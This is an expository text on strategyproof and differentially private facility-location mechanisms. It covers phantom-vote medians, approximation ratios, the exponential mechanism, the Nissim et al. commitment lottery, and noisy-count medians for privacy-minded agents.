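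Yan and Chen (2020), in *Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms with Richer Action Spaces*, state the result as a formula. Every rule that is exactly truthful and treats all agents alike has the form

placement = median of (b₁, …, bₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₊₁),

where b₁ to bₙ are the reports and a₁ to aₙ₊₁ are fixed numbers. These fixed numbers are phantom votes: reports that the planner adds itself, independently of what the agents say. If the rule must also be efficient, so that no other placement brings one agent closer without moving another further away, n − 1 phantoms are enough.

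Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, writes several familiar rules this way:

- With all n − 1 phantoms at 0, the facility goes to the leftmost report.
- With half the phantoms at 0 and half at 1, they cancel, and it goes to the ordinary median. (If n is even, the extra phantom goes to 0.)
- With all n − 1 phantoms at 1/2, it goes to 1/2 if there are reports on both sides, and otherwise to the report nearest to 1/2.

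Putting all n + 1 phantoms at one point gives a constant placement, since they outnumber the agents.

The phantoms stay fixed whatever the agents report, so the three-case proof still works. If k agents report 1 and the others report 0, the facility goes to the (k + 1)th phantom from the left. The outcomes in these n + 1 cases therefore give every phantom's position, which determines where the facility goes for any set of reports.

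This leads to a truthful counterpart of the average. When k agents report 1 and the rest report 0, the average is k/n. The only rule in Moulin's family that agrees with it in all these cases has phantoms at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. An agent's menu is the interval between two neighbouring numbers among the phantoms and the other reports, so its length is at most 1/n. With 501 agents at 0 and 500 at 1, the rule places the facility at 0.4995, and changing one report moves it by at most about 0.001. Each agent has as little influence as under the average, and none gains by lying. The rule still isn't private, because it is deterministic.

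Rules that give each agent little influence can make the average trip longer than the median does. If three quarters of the agents live at 0 and one quarter at 1, both the average and the evenly spaced phantoms put the facility at 0.25. The average trip is then 0.375, compared with 0.25 at the median. This difference of 1/8 is the largest that either rule can produce for any list of reports.

| Rule | Largest gain from a lie | Furthest that one report moves the expected placement | Privacy | Largest excess average cost |
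|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 | for no finite ε | 0 |
| Average | less than 1/n | 1/n | for no finite ε | 1/8 |
| Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 0 | 1/n | for no finite ε | 1/8 |
| Exponential mechanism | at most tanh(ε/4) | at most tanh(ε/4) | ε-private | at most 2/(nε) |
| Always build at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | ε = 0 | 1/2 |

The costs in the last column assume honest reports. With a thousand agents and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism has a bound of 0.025 on the gain from lying and 0.02 on the excess cost. The median is better on both measures for a planner concerned only with lies told to bring the facility closer. On a line, the reason to choose the exponential mechanism must therefore be privacy, protection against mistakes, or agents whose preferences are not single-peaked.

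### Coalitions

The median also prevents groups of agents from gaining by lying together. Fotakis and Tzamos call a rule group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport so that every member gains. Yan and Chen define a stronger version, in which no coalition can help one member by misreporting without hurting another.

The median satisfies both. Suppose a coalition's lies move the facility to the right of m. Then at least one member who lives at m or to its left must have reported a location to the right of m. That member is now further from the facility by the full distance it moved. The same argument applies if the facility moves to the left.

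This guarantee holds for coalitions of any size, unlike the bounds for private mechanisms, but it doesn't cover the bribes described earlier.

### Which preferences and which aims

As an earlier example showed, the median's guarantee fails for an agent who wants the facility near either home or work. Private rules still limit how much such an agent can gain by lying.

Truthfulness can also fail when one agent reports locations for several people. Suppose one family has members at 0.4, 0.4 and 1 and wants to minimize their total distance to the facility. Another family has two members at 1. The median of all five addresses is 1, so the first family travels 1.2 in total. If it reports all three members at 0.4, the median moves to 0.4 and its total drops to 0.6. Yan and Chen describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz that replaces each address with the median address of its family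 and then takes the median of the results.

If agents care only about distance, the class of truthful rules is larger than Moulin's, as Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) show in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*. Under the additional rules, a small change in a report can make the placement jump. For example, a planner with one agent and two sites, 0 and 1, can build at the site nearer to the report. An agent at 0.4 who cares only about distance has no reason to lie. But if the way to 0 is uphill and the agent prefers 1, it will report 1.

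If the planner wants to minimise the longest trip instead of the total, the best placement is halfway between the leftmost and rightmost agents, but an agent can then gain by lying. With agents at 0 and 0.5, the facility goes to 0.25, but the agent at 0.5 can move it to its own location by reporting 1.

Researchers measure the loss from requiring truthfulness in such cases by the approximation ratio, the largest factor by which a rule's expected cost can exceed the best possible cost. When the cost is the longest trip, the best ratio for a deterministic truthful rule is 2, according to *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under Lₚ-norm Social Cost* by Chan, Lin and Wang (2026). The median and the leftmost report both achieve this ratio.

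Randomness lowers the ratio to 1.5, which is the best possible. The planner builds at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. If the rightmost agent reports a location a small distance h to the right of its true one, the right-hand site moves h away from it and the halfway point moves h/2 closer. Weighted by probability, each change is h/4, so they cancel.

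Privacy helps little when the objective is to minimize the longest trip. On a street of length 1, the longest trip is at most 1 however many agents there are, and a single report can change it by 1. At ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism's density at the worst placement is therefore at least 95% of its density at the best one, even with a million agents. The social cost works much better as a score because it is a sum that grows with the number of agents.

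### In the plane

On a street network without loops, a suitable median is still truthful and optimal, as Gravin and Jia (2025) recall in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*. On a ring road, every deterministic truthful rule that can place the facility anywhere on the ring is a dictatorship.

When agents can live anywhere in the plane, choosing the location with the lowest social cost is no longer truthful. Suppose four agents live at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The best location is where the diagonals cross, at (2/3, 1/3), and the first agent travels 0.745. If that agent reports (0, 0.5) instead, the diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5) and it travels 0.707, a gain of 0.038.

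A truthful alternative takes the median of the east–west coordinates and, separately, the median of the north–south coordinates. This point minimises the total distance if agents travel only along the two axes. A trip along the axes is at most √2 times the straight-line distance, so the straight-line social cost is at most √2 ≈ 1.414 times the optimum. Chan and colleagues note that no deterministic truthful rule that treats agents alike has a lower ratio in the plane.

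Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, improves on this by first rotating the axes by a random angle. Averaged over all angles, a trip along the axes is 4/π ≈ 1.273 times as long as the straight line, so the ratio falls to that value. The rule is exactly truthful for every angle because the angle doesn't depend on the reports. It is not known whether another randomised truthful rule can do better, but Barak shows that any such rule would have to build somewhere other than at a reported address.

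Gravin and Jia show that the ratio of the coordinate-wise median is at most about 1.547 in any number of dimensions. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proves that with at least three agents, no other deterministic truthful rule that treats agents alike has a lower worst-case ratio in any dimension.

The bounds for the exponential mechanism carry over to the plane nearly unchanged. The proof that the gain shrinks with the length of the lie uses only the triangle inequality, so in a convex region whose points are at most 1 apart, a lie of length d gains at most tanh(εd/4). The convexity argument for the social cost also carries over, but it bounds the excess average cost by 4/(nε) instead of 2/(nε). For 10,000 agents at ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.004. By comparison, a ratio of 4/π allows an excess of 0.068 if the shortest possible average trip is 0.25.

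### Several facilities

With just two facilities on a line, an agent can gain by lying if the planner chooses the placement with the lowest social cost. Suppose agents live at 0, 0.45 and 1. The lowest-cost placement serves the first two agents with one facility and the third with the other. If the planner puts each facility at the left median of its group, the facilities go to 0 and 1, and the middle agent travels 0.45. If that agent instead reports 0.6, it is grouped with the agent at 1, the facilities go to 0 and 0.6, and the middle agent travels only 0.15.

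Fotakis and Tzamos show that, with two facilities and n ≥ 5 agents, the only deterministic rule that is truthful, treats agents alike and has a bounded ratio builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports. Its ratio is n − 2. If one agent lives at 0, one at 1 and 998 at 0.5, this rule makes the 998 agents travel 0.5 each, while a facility at 0.5 and another at either end would leave only one agent travelling. They also show that for three or more facilities, no deterministic truthful rule that treats agents alike has a bounded ratio.

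Randomised rules do much better, and their ratios fell several times in 2026. For two facilities, the best known ratio had been 4 since 2010. The rule that achieves it picks one agent at random, picks a second with probability proportional to its distance from the first, and builds at their two locations. Ma and Peng (2026), in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, mix this rule with one that draws a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them. The first rule does worst when almost all agents are at one of two locations, and the second when agents are spread out. Using the first with probability 2/3 gives a ratio of 11/3 ≈ 3.667. Ma and Peng also prove that no truthful rule can have a ratio below about 1.207.

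Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, lowers the ratio on a line to 3.519 by choosing the mixing probability more precisely. For three facilities, Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Anchoring for Truthfulness*, obtain a ratio of 8, the first that doesn't grow with the population, from a rule that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered. Jia obtains 6 with a rule that picks three agents with probability proportional to the product of the two gaps between neighbours, so it favours agents who live far apart.

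Both three-facility rules extend naturally to four or more facilities, but agents can then gain by lying. The general truthful rule that Aziz and colleagues cite for this case has a ratio of up to n.

| Problem | Deterministic truthful rules that treat agents alike | Best known randomised truthful rule |
|---|---|---|
| One facility on a line | 1 | 1 |
| One facility on a line, longest trip | 2 | 1.5 |
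| One facility in the plane | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| Two facilities on a line | n − 2 | 3.519 |
| Three facilities on a line | unbounded | 6 |
| Four or more facilities on a line | unbounded | n |

The exponential mechanism works the same way for any number of facilities, K. The bound tanh(εd/4) on the gain from lying doesn't depend on K, and the welfare bound of Nissim and colleagues grows slowly with K. For 100,000 agents at ε = 0.1, the average distance to the nearest facility exceeds the minimum by at most 0.017 with two facilities and 0.028 with four. On a street one kilometre long, a planner placing four facilities can therefore come within 28 metres of the shortest possible average trip, and no agent can gain more than 25 metres by lying.

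These bounds are differences in distance, while the approximation ratios are factors, so which guarantee is stronger depends on where the agents live. If 100,000 agents are evenly spaced and the planner has two facilities, the shortest possible average trip is 0.125. The average can be as high as 0.44 under a ratio of 3.519, but only 0.142 under the private bound. If the agents all live at one of two addresses, the best average is zero, so any rule with a finite ratio must build at exactly those addresses, while the private rule may miss them. With only a thousand agents, the private bound for two facilities is 0.83, which is too large to be useful, but the truthful rule's ratio of 3.519 still holds.

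## When every report is nearly best: the objection, and a lottery that answers it

A private mechanism limits how much an agent can change its expected trip by changing its report, so an agent can neither gain nor lose much by lying. Nissim and colleagues object that, under McSherry and Talwar's approach, an honest report is nearly the best only because every report is.

In the two-site example with agents at 1/4 and 3/4, suppose ε = 0.1 and the street is one kilometre long. The agent at 1/4 expects to travel 500 metres if it reports its true location, 497 if it reports 0 and 509 if it reports 1. Every other report gives an expected distance between 497 and 509 metres, so the agent has very little reason to prefer one report to another.

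### Small gains for each agent, a large loss for the planner

Nissim and colleagues also show that a lie can be the best choice whatever the others do, and that the planner can lose a lot as a result. In their example, a seller offers a digital good that costs nothing to copy to n buyers, who each want one copy and value it at either 0.5 + μ or 1 + μ, where μ is between 0 and 0.5. The seller must charge everyone the same price, either 0.5 or 1, and draws it with the exponential mechanism, using revenue as the score. If k buyers announce the high value, the revenue would be k at a price of 1 and n/2 at a price of 0.5.

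Every buyer prefers the lower price. Announcing the low value reduces k, which makes the lower price more likely. Announcing the low value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a buyer whatever the others announce.

Suppose a thousand buyers all value the good at 1 + μ, and ε = 0.1. If they are honest, the price is almost certainly 1 and the seller earns about 1,000. If they all announce the low value, the price is almost certainly 0.5 and the seller earns about 500. But no single buyer can gain more than 0.00625 by lying, and when all the others are honest, the gain is less than 10⁻¹². Privacy lets one report change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but a thousand reports together can change it by a factor of up to e^(1000ε).

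The same can happen on a street. Suppose the only sites are at 0 and 1, with 600 agents living at 0.45 and 400 at 1. If everyone is honest, the social cost is 670 for site 0 and 330 for site 1, so at ε = 0.1 the exponential mechanism almost certainly picks site 1. But an agent at 0.45 is slightly closer to site 0, so its best report is 0, whatever the others report. If all 600 report 0, the mechanism almost certainly picks site 0, and the average trip rises from 0.33 to 0.67. None of them could have gained more than about 0.001 by lying alone.

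### Lying to protect one's privacy

Xiao points out that if agents ignore small changes in their expected trip, as the argument for approximate truthfulness assumes, those that care about privacy may prefer a false report because it reveals less about them. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, likewise note that the potential gain from telling the truth is as small as the gain from lying. A smaller ε doesn't remove this problem, because it reduces both what the placement reveals about an agent and what the agent loses by hiding its address.

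People do say they lie to protect their privacy. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 79.6% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt the question violated their privacy. About 10% said questions other than the usual demographic ones had led them to answer untruthfully, and they most often mentioned requests for a phone number, name or zip code. But these workers usually gain nothing from answering accurately, whereas an agent on the street wants the facility nearby.

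### A slight preference for honesty

One reply to the objection is that honesty needs only a small advantage over lying, and that people already have some reason to prefer it. Leung and Lui (2014), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, give two reasons to expect honesty when lies gain little: telling the truth is easier than working out a profitable lie, and lying can be psychologically uncomfortable.

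There is good evidence that people are averse to lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 experimental studies, covering 44,390 participants in 47 countries. In a typical study, participants roll a die in private, report the result, and receive more money for a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff of an honest group and 1 is the payoff of a group that always reports the best result, participants averaged 0.234. They therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

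In further experiments with more than 1,600 participants, Abeler and his co-authors found that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Participants exaggerated less when the experimenters could see the true result. The model they fitted to the data includes a fixed loss of utility for telling any lie. If agents on a street have the same aversion to lying, it could easily outweigh a gain of a few metres.

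However, the size of the possible gain, which ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, made almost no difference to how much people lied in these studies. A private mechanism is supposed to discourage lying by making the gain small, but this finding suggests that some people lie even for very small gains. A die roll also reveals nothing personal, so the experiments don't measure how often people lie to protect their privacy.

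Evidence on whether added noise makes people more honest is mixed. Blume, Lai and Lim (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, tested randomised response in the laboratory. Participants told the truth more often than under direct questioning, but their answers conveyed less information overall because of the noise. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found in nine experiments that the noise can make people less candid than direct questioning does, because they worry that others will read an innocent answer as an admission. In both papers, the noise was in each person's answer. People might behave differently if a planner added randomness only to the placement.

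### Binding reports

The planner can also penalize lying by holding agents to their reports. Pai and Roth suggest this for the sale of digital goods. A buyer must buy if the price is no higher than the value it announced, and can't buy otherwise. A buyer that overstates its value may have to pay more than the good is worth to it, so some reports are now clearly bad.

In the example with prices of 0.5 and 1, binding reports can completely remove the incentive to lie. For a buyer with the high value, let y be the probability that the price is 1 if the buyer reports honestly, and let x be the lower probability that the price is 1 if the buyer reports the low value.

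1. If it is honest, it always gets the good, and its expected surplus is 0.5 + μ − 0.5y.
2. If it lies, it gets the good only when the price is 0.5, and its expected surplus is (0.5 + μ)(1 − x).
3. The lie therefore pays only if y/x is greater than 1 + 2μ.
4. One announcement changes the revenue at a price of 1 by 1 and leaves the revenue at 0.5 unchanged, so y/x is less than e^(ε/2).

At ε = 0.1, honesty is therefore the best choice whenever μ is at least 0.026. A buyer with the low value has no reason to lie either, because reporting the high value makes a price of 1 more likely and would require the buyer to pay it.

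Binding reports are not enough without privacy. In another example from Nissim and colleagues, buyers value a good at 1/n or 1 + μ, and the seller charges either 1/n or 1, whichever earns more, choosing the higher price in a tie. Suppose all buyers have the high value but announce the low one. Each pays 1/n, and if one of them switched to the truth, the price would rise to 1. Nobody wants to switch, even if the reports are binding, so the seller earns 1/n per buyer instead of 1. Because a single report can change the price this much, the threat of missing a purchase doesn't deter buyers from misreporting.

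In facility location, a binding report means that an agent must use the facility nearest to its *reported* location. This matters only if there are at least two facilities.

### When lies are short

The planner can tolerate small misreports. As noted earlier, if no agent misreports its location by more than β, the average cost exceeds the optimum by at most 2β plus the mechanism's own error.

The figure of 2β can't be much lower. Suppose the only sites are 0 and 1, and 10,000 agents live at 0.6 but all report 0.49. At ε = 0.1 the exponential mechanism almost certainly picks site 0, so everyone travels 0.6 instead of 0.4. The excess is 0.2, just under the 2β of 0.22.

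However, the exponential mechanism does not discourage long lies. It limits an agent's gain to 2εd, where d is the length of the lie, but an agent that loses nothing by lying can still choose a long lie. The 600 agents at 0.45 did best by reporting 0. Nissim and colleagues therefore combine the exponential mechanism with a penalty that grows with the length of the lie.

### The lottery

The planner collects the reports and then chooses at random between two mechanisms.

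- With probability 1 − q, it runs the exponential mechanism, and agents use whichever facility they like.
- With probability q, it runs the commitment mechanism, which picks the placements without looking at the reports and then makes each agent use the facility nearest to its reported location.

Under the commitment mechanism, a lie can only send the agent to the wrong facility, because it can't change where the facilities are. Honesty is therefore always best under that mechanism, and if q is large enough, the expected loss from a lie outweighs what the agent could gain under the exponential mechanism. The planner wants q to be small, because the commitment mechanism can place facilities poorly.

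Nissim and colleagues illustrate the idea with a government that can fund only two of three retraining programmes and wants to send each person to their favourite of the two. Someone who ranks the programmes A, B, C might put B last to improve A's chances. The lottery makes this risky, because if the government randomly draws B and C, it sends that person to C, their real last choice.

### Exact truthfulness on a grid

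Suppose agents and facilities can only be at the points 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. The commitment mechanism picks one of the m pairs of neighbouring points at random. It puts one facility at the left point and the remaining K − 1 at the right.

Suppose m = 10 and an agent at 0.3 reports 0.5. If the mechanism draws the points 0.3 and 0.4, the agent must go to 0.4 even though there is a facility at its home. If it draws 0.4 and 0.5, the agent travels 0.2 instead of 0.1. With any other pair, the lie makes no difference. Each pair has probability 1/10, so the agent's expected loss is 0.02.

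The general theorem describes the penalty with two numbers. For each true location and each lie, find the placement at which the lie costs the agent most. The gap γ is the smallest of these costs. The number p̃ is the smallest probability that the commitment mechanism gives to any of the placements it uses to tell locations apart. Every lie then costs at least p̃γ in expectation under the commitment mechanism, and it gains at most 2ε under the exponential mechanism. The lottery is therefore exactly truthful if

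q × p̃ × γ ≥ 2ε.

Every lie makes the agent strictly worse off, whatever the others report, which also answers the objection that all reports are nearly equally good. On the grid, p̃ and γ are both 1/m, so the condition becomes q ≥ 2εm².

A larger ε makes the exponential mechanism more accurate but requires a larger q. Nissim and colleagues balance the two by setting ε proportional to √(ln n / n), apart from constants inside the logarithm. The expected average cost then exceeds the optimum by at most

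(6m/√n) × √(ln(n(m + 1)^K / (2m²))),

which also shrinks like √(ln n / n) as the population grows.

The commitment mechanism has to penalise lies at a rate that doesn't depend on n. If the planner instead picked one agent at random and let it decide the placement, agents would have a reason to be honest, but the guaranteed penalty for lying would be only γ/n. That is too small to offset a possible gain of order √(ln n / n).

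The condition q ≥ 2εm² combines the largest possible gain with the smallest possible penalty, although no single lie has both. Under this commitment mechanism, a lie of length d lengthens the agent's expected trip by exactly d/m, because dm of the m pairs send it to the wrong facility and each adds 1/m to its trip. Under the exponential mechanism, the agent gains at most εd/4 from the same lie. The d cancels, so the planner only needs q ≥ εm/4. The table compares the two conditions for two facilities and m = 10, with ε chosen separately for each condition.

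| Agents | Excess average cost with q = 2εm² | Excess average cost with q = εm/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no useful bound | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

### Only long lies are ruled out on a continuous street

If agents can live anywhere on the street, they can misreport their location by as small a distance as they like, so γ is zero. Nissim and colleagues use a different commitment mechanism for this case. It picks a whole number X at random from 1 to m̄ and puts two facilities a distance 2^(−X) apart at a random position on the street. Any further facilities share the right-hand point. Each agent again has to use the facility nearest its report.

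Suppose an agent at 0.6 reports 0.2. If X = 3, the facilities are 0.125 apart, for example at 0.3 and 0.425. An honest agent would use the one at 0.425 and travel 0.175, but the liar must use the one at 0.3 and travel 0.3. The mechanism draws X from several values so that, for each length of lie, some possible spacing makes the liar travel farther.

For a lie of length d, at least one spacing is between d/4 and d/2. The mechanism picks it with probability 1/m̄. Suppose the false report is to the left of the agent's home. With probability at least d/2, the left facility then lands between the false report and the midpoint between report and home. In that case the liar has to use the left facility although the right one is closer to its home, and this costs it at least d/4. For a false report to the right, the same holds with left and right swapped. The expected penalty is therefore at least

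(1/m̄) × (d/2) × (d/4) = d²/(8m̄).

This holds for lies of length 2^(−(m̄−1)) or more.

The penalty shrinks with the square of d, while the bound on the gain, 2εd, shrinks only in proportion to d. For short lies, the possible gain is therefore larger than the guaranteed penalty. The lottery is sure to make a lie unprofitable only if q × d²/(8m̄) ≥ 2εd, or

d ≥ 16εm̄/q.

With the flat bound of 2ε on the gain, the condition would be q × d²/(8m̄) ≥ 2ε, or d ≥ 4√(εm̄/q). This threshold is the square root of the one obtained with the distance factor. For example, if ε = 0.00001, m̄ = 8 and q = 0.128, the bound with the distance factor rules out lies longer than 0.01, while the flat bound rules out only those longer than 0.1. On a street one kilometre long, these thresholds are 10 and 100 metres. By the 2β rule, the remaining lies can add 0.02 to the average cost under the bound with the distance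 factor and 0.2 under the flat bound.

The distance factor also makes the error shrink faster as the population grows. If the planner chooses ε and q to minimise the total error, that error is of order n^(−1/3) with the distance factor and n^(−1/4) without it, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### How many agents the theorem needs

Theorem 3 of Nissim and colleagues puts these pieces together. For a large enough population, the lottery's expected average cost exceeds the optimum by at most

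32√(K + 1) × n^(−1/3) × ln n,

as long as agents use undominated strategies. A report is dominated if some other report is never worse for the agent and sometimes better, whatever the others do. The theorem thus assumes only that agents avoid lies that are clearly worse than the truth. They may still tell short lies.

The constant 32 is the sum of three parts. The short lies account for 24, the randomness of the exponential mechanism for 6, and the chance of running the commitment mechanism for 2. (The printed proof has 8 instead of 16 in one formula for q, but the bound still holds.)

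The bound is useless for ordinary populations. The average cost can never exceed the optimum by more than 1, and with K = 1 the formula falls below 1 only when n reaches about 800 million. The lottery also doesn't work for K = 1, because every agent has to use the only facility whatever it reports, so lying carries no penalty. A planner with one facility can use the median instead. With two facilities, the formula falls below 1 at about 1.6 billion agents. Building at 1/4 and 3/4 regardless of the reports keeps the average cost within 0.25 of the optimum, and the theorem guarantees a smaller gap only for more than about 190 billion agents.

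The choice of parameters is part of the problem. For a billion agents and two facilities, the theorem sets ε to about 0.0000017 and q to about 0.0007, and these values rule out only lies of at least a quarter of the street's length.

The sharper bound on the gain, εd/4, lowers the threshold from 16εm̄/q to 2εm̄/q. Suppose there are 12 million agents and two facilities, and the planner sets ε = 0.00013, m̄ = 6 and q = 0.05. Agents then can't gain from lies longer than 1/32 of the street, and the average cost exceeds the optimum by at most 0.20, compared with 3.9 from the formula in Theorem 3 at that population. The lottery still needs millions of agents on a continuous street, but only 10,000 on the coarse grid for the same guarantee.

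### What the planner gives up

The planner must be able to make agents use the facility it assigns to them. This is realistic for schools, where an authority can assign children, but hardly for bus stops. If agents can ignore the assignment, a lie has no penalty, and the lottery gives them no more reason to be honest than the exponential mechanism does. The assignment itself doesn't hurt honest agents, since it sends them to the facility they would have chosen anyway.

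Xiao notes that the lottery also isn't differentially private, because the assignments reveal information about the reports. If the commitment mechanism puts facilities at 0.3 and 0.4 and an agent has to use the one at 0.3, anyone who sees this learns that the agent reported a location closer to 0.3 than to 0.4. An agent that reports 0 always gets the left facility and an agent that reports 1 always gets the right one, so the lottery satisfies only (ε, δ)-privacy with δ = q. In the grid example with 10,000 agents, q is 0.1, so there is a one-in-ten chance that the assignments show which side of a known point each agent claims to live on.

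The placement alone remains ε-private, because the commitment mechanism chooses it without using the reports. The planner could therefore tell each agent its assignment in confidence, but neighbours can still see which school a child attends. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) uses the same kind of lottery for agents whose utility falls when they lose privacy, and also restricts what the agents can do afterwards.

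Leung and Lui suggest that the planner could check a few reports instead of restricting what agents do. They mention addresses among the facts a planner can verify objectively. A few checks are enough because privacy keeps the gain from lying small, and a small risk of punishment offsets a small gain. At ε = 0.1, no lie under the exponential mechanism gains more than 0.025. If being caught lying is as bad for an agent as having to travel the whole street, the planner needs to check only one agent in forty, chosen at random.

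## Mechanisms that are both private and exactly truthful

The lottery makes honesty the best choice, but the planner has to control which facility each agent uses, and the assignments are not ε-private. For one facility on a line, Xiao constructs a private mechanism that avoids both problems. No agent can gain by lying, and the mechanism needs no payments or assignments. It adds random phantom votes to the reports and then takes the ordinary median.

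### Hiding the reports among random votes

The mechanism has four steps.

1. Choose q evenly spaced sites from 0 to 1 and move each report to the nearest one.
2. Count the reports at each site.
3. For each site, draw a random whole number that is at least 0, and add that many votes there.
4. Build at the median of the enlarged counts, taking the left one of two.

Suppose eleven agents each report one of five sites, and the counts are (2, 3, 1, 4, 1). The sixth report is at the third site, so the ordinary median is there. If the planner draws the added votes (0, 0, 1, 4, 3), the enlarged counts are (2, 3, 2, 8, 4). The middle vote of these 19 is the tenth, which is at the fourth site.

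The six agents at the first three sites would like the facility further left, but the planner already counts their votes on that side. Moving the median to the third site would take three more votes on the left, so no single agent can move it there by misreporting.

A lie can move the facility when the count is closer. With added votes (0, 0, 1, 2, 1), the enlarged counts are (2, 3, 2, 6, 2). The median is still at the fourth site, but one more vote at any of the first three sites would move it to the third. Only agents at the fourth or fifth site could add that vote by lying, and this would move the facility away from them.

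For each fixed draw, the added votes don't depend on the reports, so the mechanism is a median with phantoms and no agent can gain by misreporting. This property, called universal truthfulness, is stronger than truthfulness in expectation, which only rules out gains from misreporting on average over the draws. An agent would report honestly even if it knew the added votes in advance, and regardless of its attitude to risk.

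Universally truthful rules can also place facilities better than deterministic truthful rules. When two facilities must go at given candidate sites on a line, *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) shows that the best ratio for the social cost is 7 for deterministic truthful rules and between 2.5 and 3 for universally truthful ones.

### Where the privacy comes from

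Xiao starts with noise at each site that can be positive or negative and takes the value k with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|/2). He then adds a constant τ at every site so that the number of added votes is never negative. If the noise at any site before this shift exceeds τ in absolute value, he discards all the noise and adds exactly τ votes at every site.

When an agent changes its report, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Each change alters the probability of any list of enlarged counts by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), which makes e^ε for both. The cut-off at τ causes rare exceptions, so the guarantee is (ε, η)-privacy, where η is the small failure allowance called δ earlier. (Xiao's own ε is again half the one used here, so he writes this as (2ε, η).)

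With five sites, ε = 0.1 and η = 10⁻⁶, τ is 309, so each site receives between 0 and 618 added votes.

A simpler approach would be to add the noise without τ and replace any negative count with zero, but then agents can gain by lying. Xiao points out that his proof fails for this version because a deviation in the altered counts no longer corresponds to a deviation under the original median.

Suppose the sites are 0, 0.5 and 1, with a thousand agents at 0.5, a thousand at 1 and one at 0. The facility will almost certainly go to 0.5 or 1, and the agent at 0 prefers 0.5. At ε = 1, the noise at site 0 is negative with probability 0.378, and the agent's honest vote then disappears. A vote for 0.5 always counts, and in those draws it changes the result with probability 0.115. By reporting 0.5, the agent therefore raises the probability of that site by 0.043 and shortens its expected trip by 0.022.

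### Rounding on a continuous street

Rounding each agent's location to the nearest site creates no new reason to lie, even if agents can live anywhere. Let γ be the spacing between sites. A lie that changes the placement moves it at least γ further from the agent's rounded location. The agent's home is at most γ/2 from that location, so measuring from the home instead changes the distance to each placement, honest or dishonest, by at most γ/2. These changes total at most γ, so the lie cannot bring the placement closer to the agent's home.

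This argument requires that agents care only about distance. If they don't, the planner can ask each agent for its favourite site instead of its address.

Rounding adds at most γ per agent to the social cost, or nγ in total. The added votes contribute an error of order q × log(q/η)/ε. More sites reduce the first error and increase the second. Xiao sets γ = 1/√n, which gives a total excess of order

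√n × log(n/η)/ε.

The excess per agent therefore shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the exponential mechanism's bound of 2/(nε) shrinks like 1/n.

### Simpler noise and pure privacy

Chen and colleagues remove the failure allowance by changing the noise. They draw the number of votes added to each site from 0, 1, 2, …, with the probability of k proportional to e^(−εk/2), and use no constant τ or upper limit.

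The privacy proof directly bounds the probability of each placement. Suppose a draw of phantom votes puts the median at site j, and then one real vote is added or removed at any site. One extra phantom vote at j is always enough to keep the median there. So each draw that leads to j before the change has a partner that leads to j after it, with one more phantom vote at j and e^(−ε/2) times the probability. Different draws have different partners, so the probability of j falls by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Changing a report removes one vote and adds another, which gives ε-privacy with no additive allowance. Xiao's upper limit blocks this argument because a draw already at the limit has no partner.

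The accuracy bound is also short. The chosen placement is the best one for the real and added votes together. Each added vote is at most 1 away from any site, so it can raise the real agents' social cost by at most 1. The expected number of added votes per site is 1/(e^(ε/2) − 1), which is less than 2/ε, and so

expected excess in social cost < 2q/ε.

With five sites and ε = 0.1, the mechanism adds about 98 votes on average, compared with 1,545 under Xiao's noise. The bound doesn't depend on the number of agents.

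A continuous street adds a rounding error of nγ. The best spacing is then about √(2/(nε)), and the total bound is about 2√(2n/ε). For 10,000 agents at ε = 0.1, this gives 23 sites and an excess of at most 0.09 per agent, compared with a bound of 0.002 for the exponential mechanism.

These are worst-case bounds, and the order can reverse on particular lists. The next table gives approximate values for 10,000 agents at ε = 0.1.

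| Where the agents live | Rise in social cost, exponential mechanism | Rise in social cost, noisy counts with 23 sites |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5, which is a site | 20 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced | 10 | 0 |
| 5,100 at 0 and 4,900 at 1 | 20 | 53 |
| All at 0.48, between two sites | 20 | 200 |

The noisy counts work well when the agents at or near the median site far outnumber the added votes. In the third row, the agents are almost evenly split between the ends, and the added votes pull the median towards the middle. In the last row, all of the error comes from rounding 0.48 to 0.5.

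### Agents who value their privacy

Exact truthfulness guarantees that a lie does not shorten an agent's trip, but often a lie doesn't lengthen it either, so an agent that cares about privacy might still lie. Xiao raised this problem and asked whether any mechanism could solve it. Chen and colleagues answered with the mechanism above.

In their model, an agent's utility is the sum of two parts, one for the placement and one for what the placement reveals. They assume only that the second part, the privacy part, is small whenever the agent's report had little influence on the probability of the placement that occurred. Formally, let r be the highest probability that any report by the agent could give that placement, divided by the lowest. The privacy part is at most F(r), where F(r) approaches 0 as r approaches 1. Under an ε-private mechanism, r is at most e^ε, so the privacy part is at most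 F(e^ε).

To show that honesty is best, fix the other reports and the added votes, and consider any lie.

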